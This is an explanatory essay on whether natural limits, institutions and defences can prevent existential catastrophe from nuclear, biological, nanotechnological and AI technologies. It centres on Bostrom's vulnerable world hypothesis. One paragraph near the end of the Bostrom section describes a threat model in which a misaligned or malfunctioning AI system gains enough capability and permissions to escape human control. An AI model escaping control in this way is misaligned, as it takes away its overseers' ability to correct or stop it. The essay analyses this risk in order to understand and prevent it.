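# Can natural limits, institutions and defences prevent existential catastrophe from advanced technology?

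## What the question asks and how it arose

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Serious people have feared that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, self-copying machines or artificial intelligence could cause one. Others reply that some restraint will prevent it: the laws of nature, the scarcity of people who want such a thing, institutions, or defences that improve along with the weapons. People have argued over these restraints for about eighty years.

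On 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the general question to the House of Lords: "Is it possible for a scientific society to continue to exist", or must it inevitably destroy itself? The question arose from his forecast that the atomic bomb, then in its infancy, was certain to become cheaper and far more destructive. He also described how the heat of a fission explosion, in which heavy atoms split, might one day set off fusion, in which hydrogen atoms combine and release much more energy. He thought all of this was bound to happen if scientific civilization continued.

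The next speaker, Viscount Maugham, wanted to narrow the question. He said nobody could guard against every future invention, only against the secrets already in the open. To guard against the atomic bomb, he proposed that trustees hold a stock of bombs for use in reprisal. Russell's question covers all inventions, including those nobody has thought of, so a good answer for uranium does not settle it. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, treats Russell's speech as an early statement of what Nick Bostrom in 2019 named the vulnerable world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing, governance or motives change greatly. Russell spoke only of nuclear war, and the entry repeats the philosopher Toby Ord's explanation that no other technology known in 1945 looked capable of such devastation.

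Russell thought prohibitions on paper would fail because nobody could enforce them and a state seriously considering war would lose more by obeying than by cheating. He wanted an international body with sole control of atomic energy and enough strength to fight a great power, which the new United Nations lacked. He expected such a body to last once it existed, because political habits would form around it. Without it, he foresaw the end of civilized mankind, with a few people left in outlying districts who were too unscientific to make bombs. Two years later, in December 1947, he told the Royal Empire Society that another world war with atomic bombs would probably end all human, animal and vegetable life, according to NZPA's *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*.

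### Two thresholds and four points of restraint

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning that it threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Bostrom did not count a world war with conventional weapons or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential risks, because humanity as a whole could recover from either.

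In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom set a lower bar, which he called civilizational devastation. It covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people (now more than a billion) or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts longer than a decade. He chose this bar because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and a disaster could be that bad without ending the species.

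Evidence about one threshold may not apply to the other. Proof that some humans would survive any plague doesn't rule out a plague that kills two billion, and a technology that could kill two billion may still be unable to kill everyone. If only Russell's remnants in outlying districts survived, the result would certainly be devastation, but whether it was also an existential catastrophe would depend on whether their descendants ever recovered.

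The word "potential" is also disputed. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, describes Bostrom's definitions as techno-utopian but still the most popular in use. It objects to treating the failure to realise a certain kind of future as a catastrophe that may justify exceptional actions. The objection doesn't apply to extinction, but it does apply to the other half of the definition, the loss of potential. In 2002 Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if humanity permanently failed to develop advanced technology, or lived for ever under a repressive world government. Two of the strongest restraints anyone has proposed are giving up research and policing the whole planet. On this definition, either could amount to the outcome its advocates want to avoid if it went wrong and became permanent.

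A restraint is anything that keeps people from finding, obtaining or using a destructive technology, or limits the harm once someone has used it. Natural restraints come from physics, chemistry, biology and the available materials. Social restraints come from motives, norms, markets, law, treaties and policing. Defensive capacity is the ability to detect, block, survive or recover from an attack or accident. Each can act on discovery, access, use or the spread of harm.

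The atomic bomb shows that barriers to catastrophe can be strong at one stage and absent at another. Nothing prevented its discovery, since physics permits a chain reaction and physicists found it. Access has a strong natural barrier, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. Treaties have also helped limit access, and Bostrom counted only nine nuclear-armed states in 2019. Something has restrained use as well, as nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Once a bomb is used, its explosion does not cause further explosions, although fallout travels. An engineered virus needs no fissile material, so access is easier to imagine, and preventing catastrophe depends far more on limiting the spread of harm, which may stop if the virus runs out of hosts or meets quarantine and vaccines.

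The four points lie in sequence, so the chance that a given line of technology ends in catastrophe is the product of four chances, each conditional on the ones before it: that someone discovers the means, that a dangerous or careless person obtains them, that this person uses or releases them, and that the harm spreads far enough. If any of these is zero, the product is zero, so a person can be pessimistic about three points and still not fear catastrophe because of the fourth. The alarming possibility is a technology that raises several of the chances at once.

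### Joy: knowledge as the only scarce input

Bill Joy (2000) predicted something like this in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay in *Wired*, a magazine better known for its enthusiasm about technology.

He began with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. The technologies that worried him were genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, all of which could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single self-copying organism or molecular machine can become many, so even a small release can do great harm.

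Joy next argued that these technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials. The only scarce input would be knowledge, which can be copied without mining or refining anything. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He expected the knowledge to spread widely because companies were developing it for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories.

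If anyone can copy the only scarce input, destructive power passes from states to individuals. Joy wrote of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He was thinking of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy also worried about accidents, such as the "gray goo" scenario of the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, in which machines that escape from a laboratory outcompete natural bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust.

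Joy considered two other solutions before proposing his own. The first was Drexler's active shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that the shield could attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease, and that in general these technologies were too powerful to shield against in the time available. The second was moving into space, but he thought this would leave most people behind and that the emigrants might well take the problem with them. He instead proposed relinquishment, which meant stopping development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

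Joy had a precedent for relinquishing dangerous technologies. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed. He also saw that relinquishing genetics and nanotechnology would be harder to verify. Commercial and military work on the atom were reasonably separable, and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. Genetics and nanotechnology do not divide in that way, so verification would require inspecting company laboratories and cyberspace on a scale nobody had tried, with a real loss of privacy and trade secrecy. Joy wanted scientists to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

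Most of this follows if knowledge alone is enough, but Joy did little to support that premise. He did not explain how a person gets from a published paper to a working organism, which may take equipment, failed attempts and tacit knowledge (skill that people learn at the bench and find hard to write down). His own precedent is the United States giving up biological weapons, which he says it did because they would take enormous effort to create but would be easy to duplicate afterwards. That effort is a strong restraint, and it disappears only when somebody has finished the work and left a copy that others can use. So the case for relinquishment looks strongest for finished designs and samples, and much weaker for whole fields of knowledge.

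### Kurzweil: development will come anyway

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) and accepted nearly all of the danger Joy described. He wrote that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the scenarios impossible. He disagreed with Joy about how much technology to give up.

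He argued that abandoning nanotechnology as a field is not really possible, because it is the result of a trend toward smaller parts that runs through all of technology. That trend consists of a great many separate projects with different goals, and nobody is in charge of it. Any company or country that dropped out would ruin itself economically, and cancer patients would lose treatments. A broad ban would also drive the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics or regulation, and might give terrorists a monopoly on the expertise.

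Instead of broad relinquishment, Kurzweil proposed a "fine-grained" kind, in which engineers would agree not to build machines that can replicate in a natural environment. They might also adopt the "Broadcast Architecture", a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which replicators get their instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them, so replication stops if the server is switched off. Kurzweil admitted that living things cannot work this way, which makes biotechnology the harder case in this respect. He also proposed regulators, computer-assisted surveillance by the police, and technology-specific "immune" responses.

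Kurzweil's evidence for the immune responses was the computer virus, a self-replicating program that people once feared would destroy computer networks. Defences developed alongside viruses, and he put the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill people by arguing that more people write them, and society does less to stop them, because they are not deadly. A lethal replicator, he argued, would provoke a far more intense response. He may be right about that, but antivirus software improved through thousands of infections that programmers survived and could study. An intense response cannot replace that experience if the first infection is catastrophic.

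Kurzweil and Joy later moved closer to agreement. In October 2005, after American authorities published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 million people, they protested together in the *New York Times* in *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005). As quoted by the Foresight Institute, they called for international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications, and for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against biological threats. Kurzweil had come to support limits on a specific piece of knowledge, and Joy now wanted a large defensive programme, although in 2000 he had dismissed the idea of shields against these technologies.

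### Brown and Duguid: society as a brake

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about what to do, but both based their predictions mainly on the technology. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought this was their mistake. Joy had complained that we were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Within weeks, Brown and Duguid (2000) replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* that he saw no brakes because he was looking only at the technology. They expanded this argument the following year.

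The best example in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) is the household nuclear reactor. The paper reports that in 1940 the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium-235 would heat and light every home, and that a plant the size of a typewriter would power the family car. He described the remaining problems as "difficulties of detail". A 1945 book anticipated replacing 30 million American cars with atomic ones. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Technical problems caused some of the shortfall, and much of the rest came from protest, regulators, anxious neighbours, and the commercial interests of coal and gas. Brown and Duguid call this style of forecasting counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", because the forecaster assumes that after the first step all the others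 will be easy.

Genetically modified crops are their other main case, and were a more recent one when they wrote. In the late 1990s the large agricultural companies seemed to face little opposition, and nobody could have predicted from the genetics how that would change. European campaigners put up legal and regulatory obstacles, protesters in India attacked seed companies, Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, and grain buyers rejected carloads that might contain traces of StarLink, a modified corn. The licence for StarLink had earned its maker less than $1 million, and the contamination was costing it hundreds of millions.

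Brown and Duguid add a material limit to the social one. A new organism or device depends on an environment that feeds it and does not kill it, and early artificial replicators would be so weak that they could survive only under careful control. This dependence gives people a way to contain them. Even the invasive seaweed then spreading off France and California needed a niche without predators. Unlike the species it displaced, humans can organise a response to a threat, and Brown and Duguid cite sanitary codes, the tracking of contagious disease and norms against spitting in public as examples. They expect laboratories to respond in a similar way, since researchers in a connected field watch one another and spread countermeasures through the same connections.

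Brown and Duguid also class Thomas Malthus, H. G. Wells and Joy as self-unfulfilling prophets, whose alarms help to set off the response that proves them wrong. Malthus calculated around 1800 that within two centuries population would grow 256-fold and food production only ninefold. Population grew about sixfold, and food kept up. Exaggerated alarms also do harm. People used Malthus's arithmetic to justify the harsh Poor Laws, and Brown and Duguid worried that an inflated threat from new technology would make civil liberties look like a luxury.

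Their conclusion is more modest than the title of the 2001 chapter suggests. They write that the ties between people, technology and environment "do not guarantee humanity a secure future by any means", but are its best hope. They call for new institutions, and for as much energy to go into designing them as has gone into the technology. They think Joy will turn out to be wrong if society acts on what he said.

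This argument is persuasive as a correction to bad forecasting, but it has a large gap as grounds for safety. Household reactors and modified crops were products, and a product needs the support or tolerance of investors, regulators, neighbours and customers to succeed. Any of these groups can stop it by refusing, but a person who means to release a pathogen doesn't need their consent. Brown and Duguid play this case down. They describe Joy as worried less about malicious people than about technologies that get out of hand altogether, but Joy wrote of accidents and abuses together, and named deliberate terrorism among his fears about genetic engineering.

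In Brown and Duguid's own nuclear example, protest and regulation slowed civilian reactors, but in the same decades governments used the same physics to build weapons, and the world's stock of warheads peaked at around 70,000. The forces that could stop a power station had much less influence over a state that wanted a bomb. Even Langer worried about uranium-235 reaching "eccentrics and criminals", and Brown and Duguid remark in a footnote that one Scottish nuclear plant had recently failed to account for nearly 375 pounds of uranium. Genetically modified crops are no more reassuring. When Joy wrote, more than half the world's soybeans and a third of its corn already carried genes from other forms of life. The backlash hurt sales and share prices but did not end the use of the technique, and StarLink cost so much because it had turned up where it should not have been.

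Some of their argument still applies to a determined attacker. Natural limits apply whatever a person's motive, so a replicator that cannot survive outside a tank will not survive if a murderer releases it. People in close-knit laboratories may notice a colleague behaving strangely. Social restraints that only delay a technology can still be very valuable if people use the delay to prepare.

Later progress in artificial intelligence has undercut one part of their reply. Brown and Duguid wrote that strong artificial intelligence was forever just around the next corner, that robots could not learn significantly, and that computer science was nearly as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a conference in 2000 where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. Machines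 now learn from huge amounts of text, converse fluently and carry out long pieces of skilled work. Joy's guess that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030 has held up much better. This does not refute the claim that society shapes technology, but it does mean that a technology's failure to arrive on time is poor evidence that it will never arrive. Brown and Duguid had relied on such evidence for robots and, to some extent, for nanotechnology.

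### Disasters that leave no second attempt

Bostrom's 2002 paper raises a more general difficulty for anyone who trusts in institutions. People learned to handle danger by trial and error. Bostrom's examples of such dangers include wild animals, hostile tribes, poisonous foods, car accidents, Chernobyl, Bhopal, two world wars, influenza, smallpox and AIDS. All of them left survivors, who changed their habits and wrote new rules. Existing norms, agencies and security policies developed through that process.

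Societies cannot wait for an existential catastrophe, limit the damage and improve next time, because nobody would be left to learn from it. They would have to foresee a new type of threat and pay to prevent it before anything had gone wrong, and Bostrom saw several reasons why they might not. Nobody has witnessed such a disaster, so people's fear of it is poorly calibrated. Safety from it is also a global public good, because every country benefits regardless of who pays, so each is tempted to let others pay. Prevention must also be more reliable than for other threats. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may work well enough despite some violations, but with a machine that replicates in the wild, Bostrom wrote, "even a single breach could be terminal".

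Most of the institutions that Brown and Duguid admire were created after harm had occurred. Sanitary codes followed epidemics, and the nuclear commissions followed Hiroshima. Their record is evidence that societies can repair themselves after a disaster, whereas Bostrom says they need to be able to act before one happens.

His argument shows that past success with survivable disasters is weak evidence that the institutions will succeed against unsurvivable ones, but it does not show that they will fail. It is also weaker where a catastrophe has smaller versions that a society can practise on. Bostrom himself notes that the measures which contain ordinary epidemics would also reduce the risk from engineered pandemics. It is much less clear what the smaller version would be for a machine that consumes the biosphere. A blunter reply, in an essay published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute,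 is that humans are too weak to build a weapon that kills everyone but strong enough to recover from their errors. If the first claim is true, it rules out extinction, but it would have to be shown separately for each technology. The second claim assumes that there would be survivors.

Brown and Duguid's hope that warnings can substitute for experience remains, and the evidence from the nuclear case is mixed. Russell told the Lords in 1945 that the Russians would have bombs as good as the American ones within a few years, and urged his country to use that time to win their cooperation. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949, and Joy recounts that by 1955 both sides had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Bostrom observes that people predicted the arms race and it happened anyway. The nuclear war that Russell also warned of has not happened, but it is hard to tell from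 a single run of history how much of this is due to the warnings, to fear of reprisal or to luck.

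## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Russell and Joy had warned that science might give people the means to destroy civilization, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, earlier writers neither defined the idea precisely nor analysed it rigorously. Bostrom tried to do both in 2019. He compared inventing to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix good with bad. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilization that invents it. Nobody has yet drawn one, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, so humanity is currently relying on the hope that the urn contains no black ones.

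### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact about the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Fortunately, fissile material turned out to be very hard to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

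This is less silly than it sounds, because the energy in a bomb is cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity. The main expense was finding and building a way to release it, and before the 1930s nobody had reason to think that would be hard.

In the imagined history, Szilard would first try secrecy, as he did in real life. He could ask other physicists to stop publishing, but few would agree without a reason, and giving the reason would spread the idea. Meanwhile, physics would keep advancing until any inventive science student could work it out. Very little information can be enough to work out a design. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb,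 but gave only an outline. According to Nielsen, the physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out the design. No explosion followed, because plutonium oxide is still hard to get, a barrier that would not exist with easy nukes.

The government might next ban nuclear physics outside its own guarded laboratories. It would have to close university departments and defend the ban in court without revealing its purpose. The dismissed physicists would have time to wonder about the secret, and some would guess it. One might tell a colleague to show off. Another might publish on principle, as an American magazine did with hydrogen bomb secrets in the late 1970s. Foreign scientists would make the discovery themselves in any case.

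The remaining option is confiscation. Civilization cannot do without metal, but the police could seize batteries and glass. Bostrom thinks voters would accept this after a few cities had been destroyed. Even so, broken glass would lie scattered across the landscape for years, and some people would have hidden batteries. Enforcement would involve informers, police raids on homes and perhaps execution on the spot. This is his optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. Their descendants could make bombs again once they relearned how to make sheet glass and generators.

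The story is not evidence that any such technology exists. Bostrom uses it to ask whether social restraints alone could have prevented catastrophe if fissile material had been easy to make. He concludes that they could not, which seems right for this case. If so, people in 1945 owed much of their safety to the luck that fissile material is hard to make.

### The claim itself

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point have a set of capabilities that makes "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", and this will hold unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

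- States have limited means of preventive policing. They cannot watch and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even where over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has limited means of global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between countries, least of all when vital national security is at stake.
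- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely for money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The word "anarchic" here covers individuals as well as states. Even well-run countries do not prevent every murder, and that failure would matter far more if murderers had much stronger weapons.

Devastation means reaching the threshold from the previous section, which is high. A death toll of 15 per cent of the world's population is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza as a share of population. The economic alternative, losing over half of world GDP for more than a decade, is far worse than the Great Depression, which cut world output by 15 per cent or less and mostly passed within a few years.

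Bostrom also describes a stronger hypothesis, that some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe. He does not rely on it, and his examples often fall short of existential catastrophe. The survivors in his "easy nukes" scenario, like Russell's remnants in outlying districts, might recover.

Bostrom calls the truth of even the weaker hypothesis an open question, although he thinks the evidence makes it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also doesn't think that civilization is doomed if it is true. A period of vulnerability can end when people find an affordable defence or lose the ability to make the weapon. They might also change policing, governance or motives enough to prevent the disaster. For some black balls, he thinks this would require surveillance of everybody, which is the most disputed part of his paper.

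The definition is imprecise in two ways. Nobody has an independent measure of "sufficiently", so if civilization came through a dangerous invention unharmed, a defender of the hypothesis could always reply that it must have left the default condition by enough. Bostrom also gives no period within which devastation becomes extremely likely, and any constant risk makes it so eventually. At one chance in a thousand per year, the chance of getting through 5,000 years is below 1 per cent, but few people would call a world vulnerable for that reason alone. His own examples play out over years or decades, and it makes sense to read the hypothesis as referring to that timescale.

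### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why. This matters because a restraint that works well against one kind may do nothing about another.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, the people who act are responsible and mean no harm, but they use a technology because they wrongly judge that its benefits exceed its risks. The example is a particle physics experiment that unexpectedly starts turning ordinary matter into "strange matter" and consumes the planet. Physicists have put the chance of this at practically zero. The greater worry is a mistake in the analysis, like the one that led American designers in 1954 to expect a 6-megaton explosion from a bomb that produced 15 megatons. Risk assessment would have failed, and police and treaties would not help because nobody would see a reason to forbid the experiment.

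He keeps the Type-0 category narrow, counting a disaster only if even a perfectly coordinated humanity would have chosen to proceed with the technology. If the wartime bomb designers had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had gone ahead for fear that Hitler would build the bomb first, he would not count the resulting disaster as Type-0, because rivalry would have caused it, even though nobody wanted it.

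A Type-1 vulnerability, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", arises when a technology makes it easy for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction, and some do so out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or even curiosity. The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still qualify as a Type-1 vulnerability. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and he believes they would likely have used them. Even if nearly everybody else is decent, a few such groups could cause the disaster. Controlling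 materials does not stop them when the ingredients are everywhere, and deterrence does not stop attackers who do not mind being caught or killed.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, the destroyers are powerful actors, usually states, with ordinary motives. The Cold War became more stable in the 1960s, when each superpower could hide enough missiles in submarines to strike back after an attack. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, warheads were easier to destroy from a distance, and nobody could detect a launch. Only the side that struck first would then survive more or less unharmed. Even if both governments wanted peace, either might attack for fear that the other was about to. Fear of reprisal, which many people credit with preventing nuclear war, would no longer restrain them. Better policing within each country would not help, since the governments themselves would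 be the danger.

Bostrom places a race to build superintelligent AI here too, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Whether the incentives favour racing depends on what the rivals believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each decide whether to pause. If both expect their losses from a catastrophe to exceed a certain threshold, pausing is the rational choice for each. Under some other conditions, a race is the only stable outcome. Under others, both could gain from a pause but do not trust each other enough to agree on one. The model is much simpler than the real situation, but it suggests that evidence about a danger can sometimes remove the incentive to risk it, even without a world authority.

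In Type-2b, very many people each do a little damage for an everyday reason such as saving money, and the total is devastating even if none of them is powerful. The example is a worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3. Markets fail to prevent this because the person who burns the fuel does not pay for the harm. National laws can fail too, since each country is tempted to let the others cut emissions instead.

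Appeals to conscience would probably not be enough. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world. Making people twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, would avert disaster only if the saving fell between the two figures. The agreement that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals is more encouraging. Damage of this kind often builds up slowly and in plain sight, so governments can punish polluters afterwards.

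*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a danger from AI that could belong to more than one of these types. It defines a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to escape human control if something triggers it. The trigger is misalignment (the system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) or plain malfunction, and no malicious person is needed. By Bostrom's rules this would be Type-0 if even a united humanity would have deployed the system by mistake, and Type-2a if competition pushed developers into deploying it. Better testing might be enough to prevent the mistake, whereas competition also calls for an agreement between the developers.

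### The arithmetic of a few bad actors

If only one in a million of the leaders able to launch a nuclear attack would actually want to, the world could relax, because there are only a handful of them. The same fraction is alarming when millions of people can act. Suppose that N people are able to cause a catastrophe, that a share q of them are willing, and that each attempt succeeds with probability s. A given person then causes the catastrophe with probability qs. If people act independently, the chance that none of the N does so is (1 − qs) multiplied by itself N times, which for small qs is very close to exp(−Nqs). So the chance of at least one success is about

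1 − exp(−Nqs).

Nqs is the average number of successes to expect. With invented values of q = one in a million and s = 1, 30,000 specialists give Nqs = 0.03 and a risk of about 3 per cent. If the technology becomes so easy that 30 million people can use it, and people are no more malicious than before, Nqs rises to 30 and the chance that nobody succeeds falls to about one in ten trillion.

| People able to act | One in a million willing, all attempts succeed | Half as many willing | One in a million willing, 1 in 100 attempts succeeds |
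|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 26% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 95% | 78% | 3% |
| 30 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 26% |

Halving the number of willing people nearly halves the risk while the risk is small, but makes no practical difference in the bottom row, where only a reduction of a hundredfold or more would help much. The formula treats q and s alike, so a hundredfold cut in willingness would reduce the risk as much as a hundredfold cut in success. But a technical obstacle that stops 99 in 100 attempts is easier to imagine than a campaign that dissuades 99 in 100 would-be mass murderers.

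Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be, so devastation might take one willing person or many thousands. Halving the residual would save civilization only if the number required fell between the residual's new size and its old one, a gap of about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number could lie anywhere in a range of three to six powers of ten, each equally likely, the chance of it falling in that gap is 5 to 10 per cent.

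If nuclear bombs were easy to make, one person could destroy a city, but it would take hundreds of attackers to devastate civilization. If everyone alive could make a bomb and one in a million were willing to use one, there would be about 8,000 attackers, and they would not need to coordinate.

The formula leaves out time. The physician John Sotos adds it in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) by giving each person a yearly probability P of ending civilization. If E people are able to do it, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. To estimate E roughly for biotechnology, he counted the people who had published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) combines this number with a yearly probability of one in a million and gets a median of 3.8 years.

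This is worth very little as a forecast. Sotos assumed both the one-in-a-million figure and a lethal technique that nobody had yet described. He intends E to include only people who could both make a pathogen and spread it through the world, and many people who publish on genetics could not. The absence of such a catastrophe since then does not refute his model, because the technique it assumes may not exist.

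*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* uses the same calculations to show that averages can mislead. If 2,755 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median survival time is 251 years. If just one of them has a 15 per cent chance, it drops to 4.2 years. That person then accounts for almost all the danger, so finding them would help more than making everyone else slightly less dangerous.

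Uncertainty about q also changes the estimate, in this case by lowering it. Suppose 3 million people can act, and q is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of catastrophe is about 50 per cent, rather than the 95 per cent in the table, because there is an even chance that nobody would cause one. So it is a mistake to put a best guess for q into the formula and treat the result as the actual risk. Imitation would raise the risk, since Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack of this kind, the idea would occur to far more people.

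### Is there any sign of a black ball?

Robin Hanson (2018), an economist who admires Bostrom's work, was sceptical in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had never seen a data series showing that guns, germs, aircraft or hacking were letting small groups do more and more damage, though he noted that many people in technology believed this. He later added a remark by the writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had plotted an index of weapons' lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

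This is a good reply to anyone who claims that the danger has been rising steadily, but a much weaker one to Bostrom, whose black ball would be a break with the past. A chart of explosives drawn in 1930 would have shown no sign of fission. Joy also expected weapons that copy themselves to remove the need for these support teams, and an index of lethality per dollar for guns and bombs cannot show whether he was right. Still, the absence of a trend should count as some evidence against a Type-1 vulnerability, which would be more plausible if small groups had been getting more destructive for decades.

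Hanson's other objection concerns how people use the hypothesis. He worried that policy built around unlikely extremes would go wrong, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For each extreme scenario that favours more government there may be another that favours less, and it is very hard to weigh one against the other. Bostrom had written almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considered them well known. Hanson answered that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits should look just as hard for unfamiliar harms. That seems fair, but it is an objection to the remedy, and the world could be vulnerable even if stronger governance would do more harm than good.

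One criticism of the urn metaphor is that the colour of each ball drawn is a surprise, whereas researchers choose what to work on and often know roughly what they will find. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and therefore thinks mainly about controlling technologies after they arrive. Policing, global governance and motives all matter at that stage, but none of them determines which inventions people pursue. Ćirković would rather map the "tech tree", the network of dependencies by which one technology makes others possible, to find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares this to car repair, in which a mechanic has a good mental map of which groups of parts do what, without knowing every part in detail.

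Bostrom had conceded much of this. He suggested that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, and strings that drag other balls out with them. He also pictured a crowd of prospectors grabbing at once instead of one careful hand. With these changes, draws are no longer complete surprises, so it becomes possible to steer research away from danger. But the mechanic works on a machine that people designed and have repaired thousands of times. Nobody has seen the far branches of the tech tree, and the technologies that matter most here are those that nobody predicted. A good map would also be dangerous. Taylor's outline was enough for one physicist to fill in the rest, and if a map of black balls were published, the apocalyptic residual would know where to look.

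Directed research can increase the risk of catastrophe as well as reduce it. Some people argue that if an easily triggered reaction could wreck the planet, it would already have happened by chance on Earth. Nielsen replies that chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. A person who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones.

### How vulnerable is the world?

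Nielsen also proposed a rival, the "friendly world hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition continues. He chose not to define it as the denial of Bostrom's hypothesis, because that denial would be true of a world in which the worst technology brought a 60 per cent chance of devastation, which nobody would call friendly. He preferred two definite positions with a continuum between them.

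Bostrom's threshold is devastation, while Nielsen writes of civilization being "extinguished", so both hypotheses can be true in the same world. This would happen if some invention will almost certainly kill two billion people but nothing can kill everyone else. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about whether the world is vulnerable.

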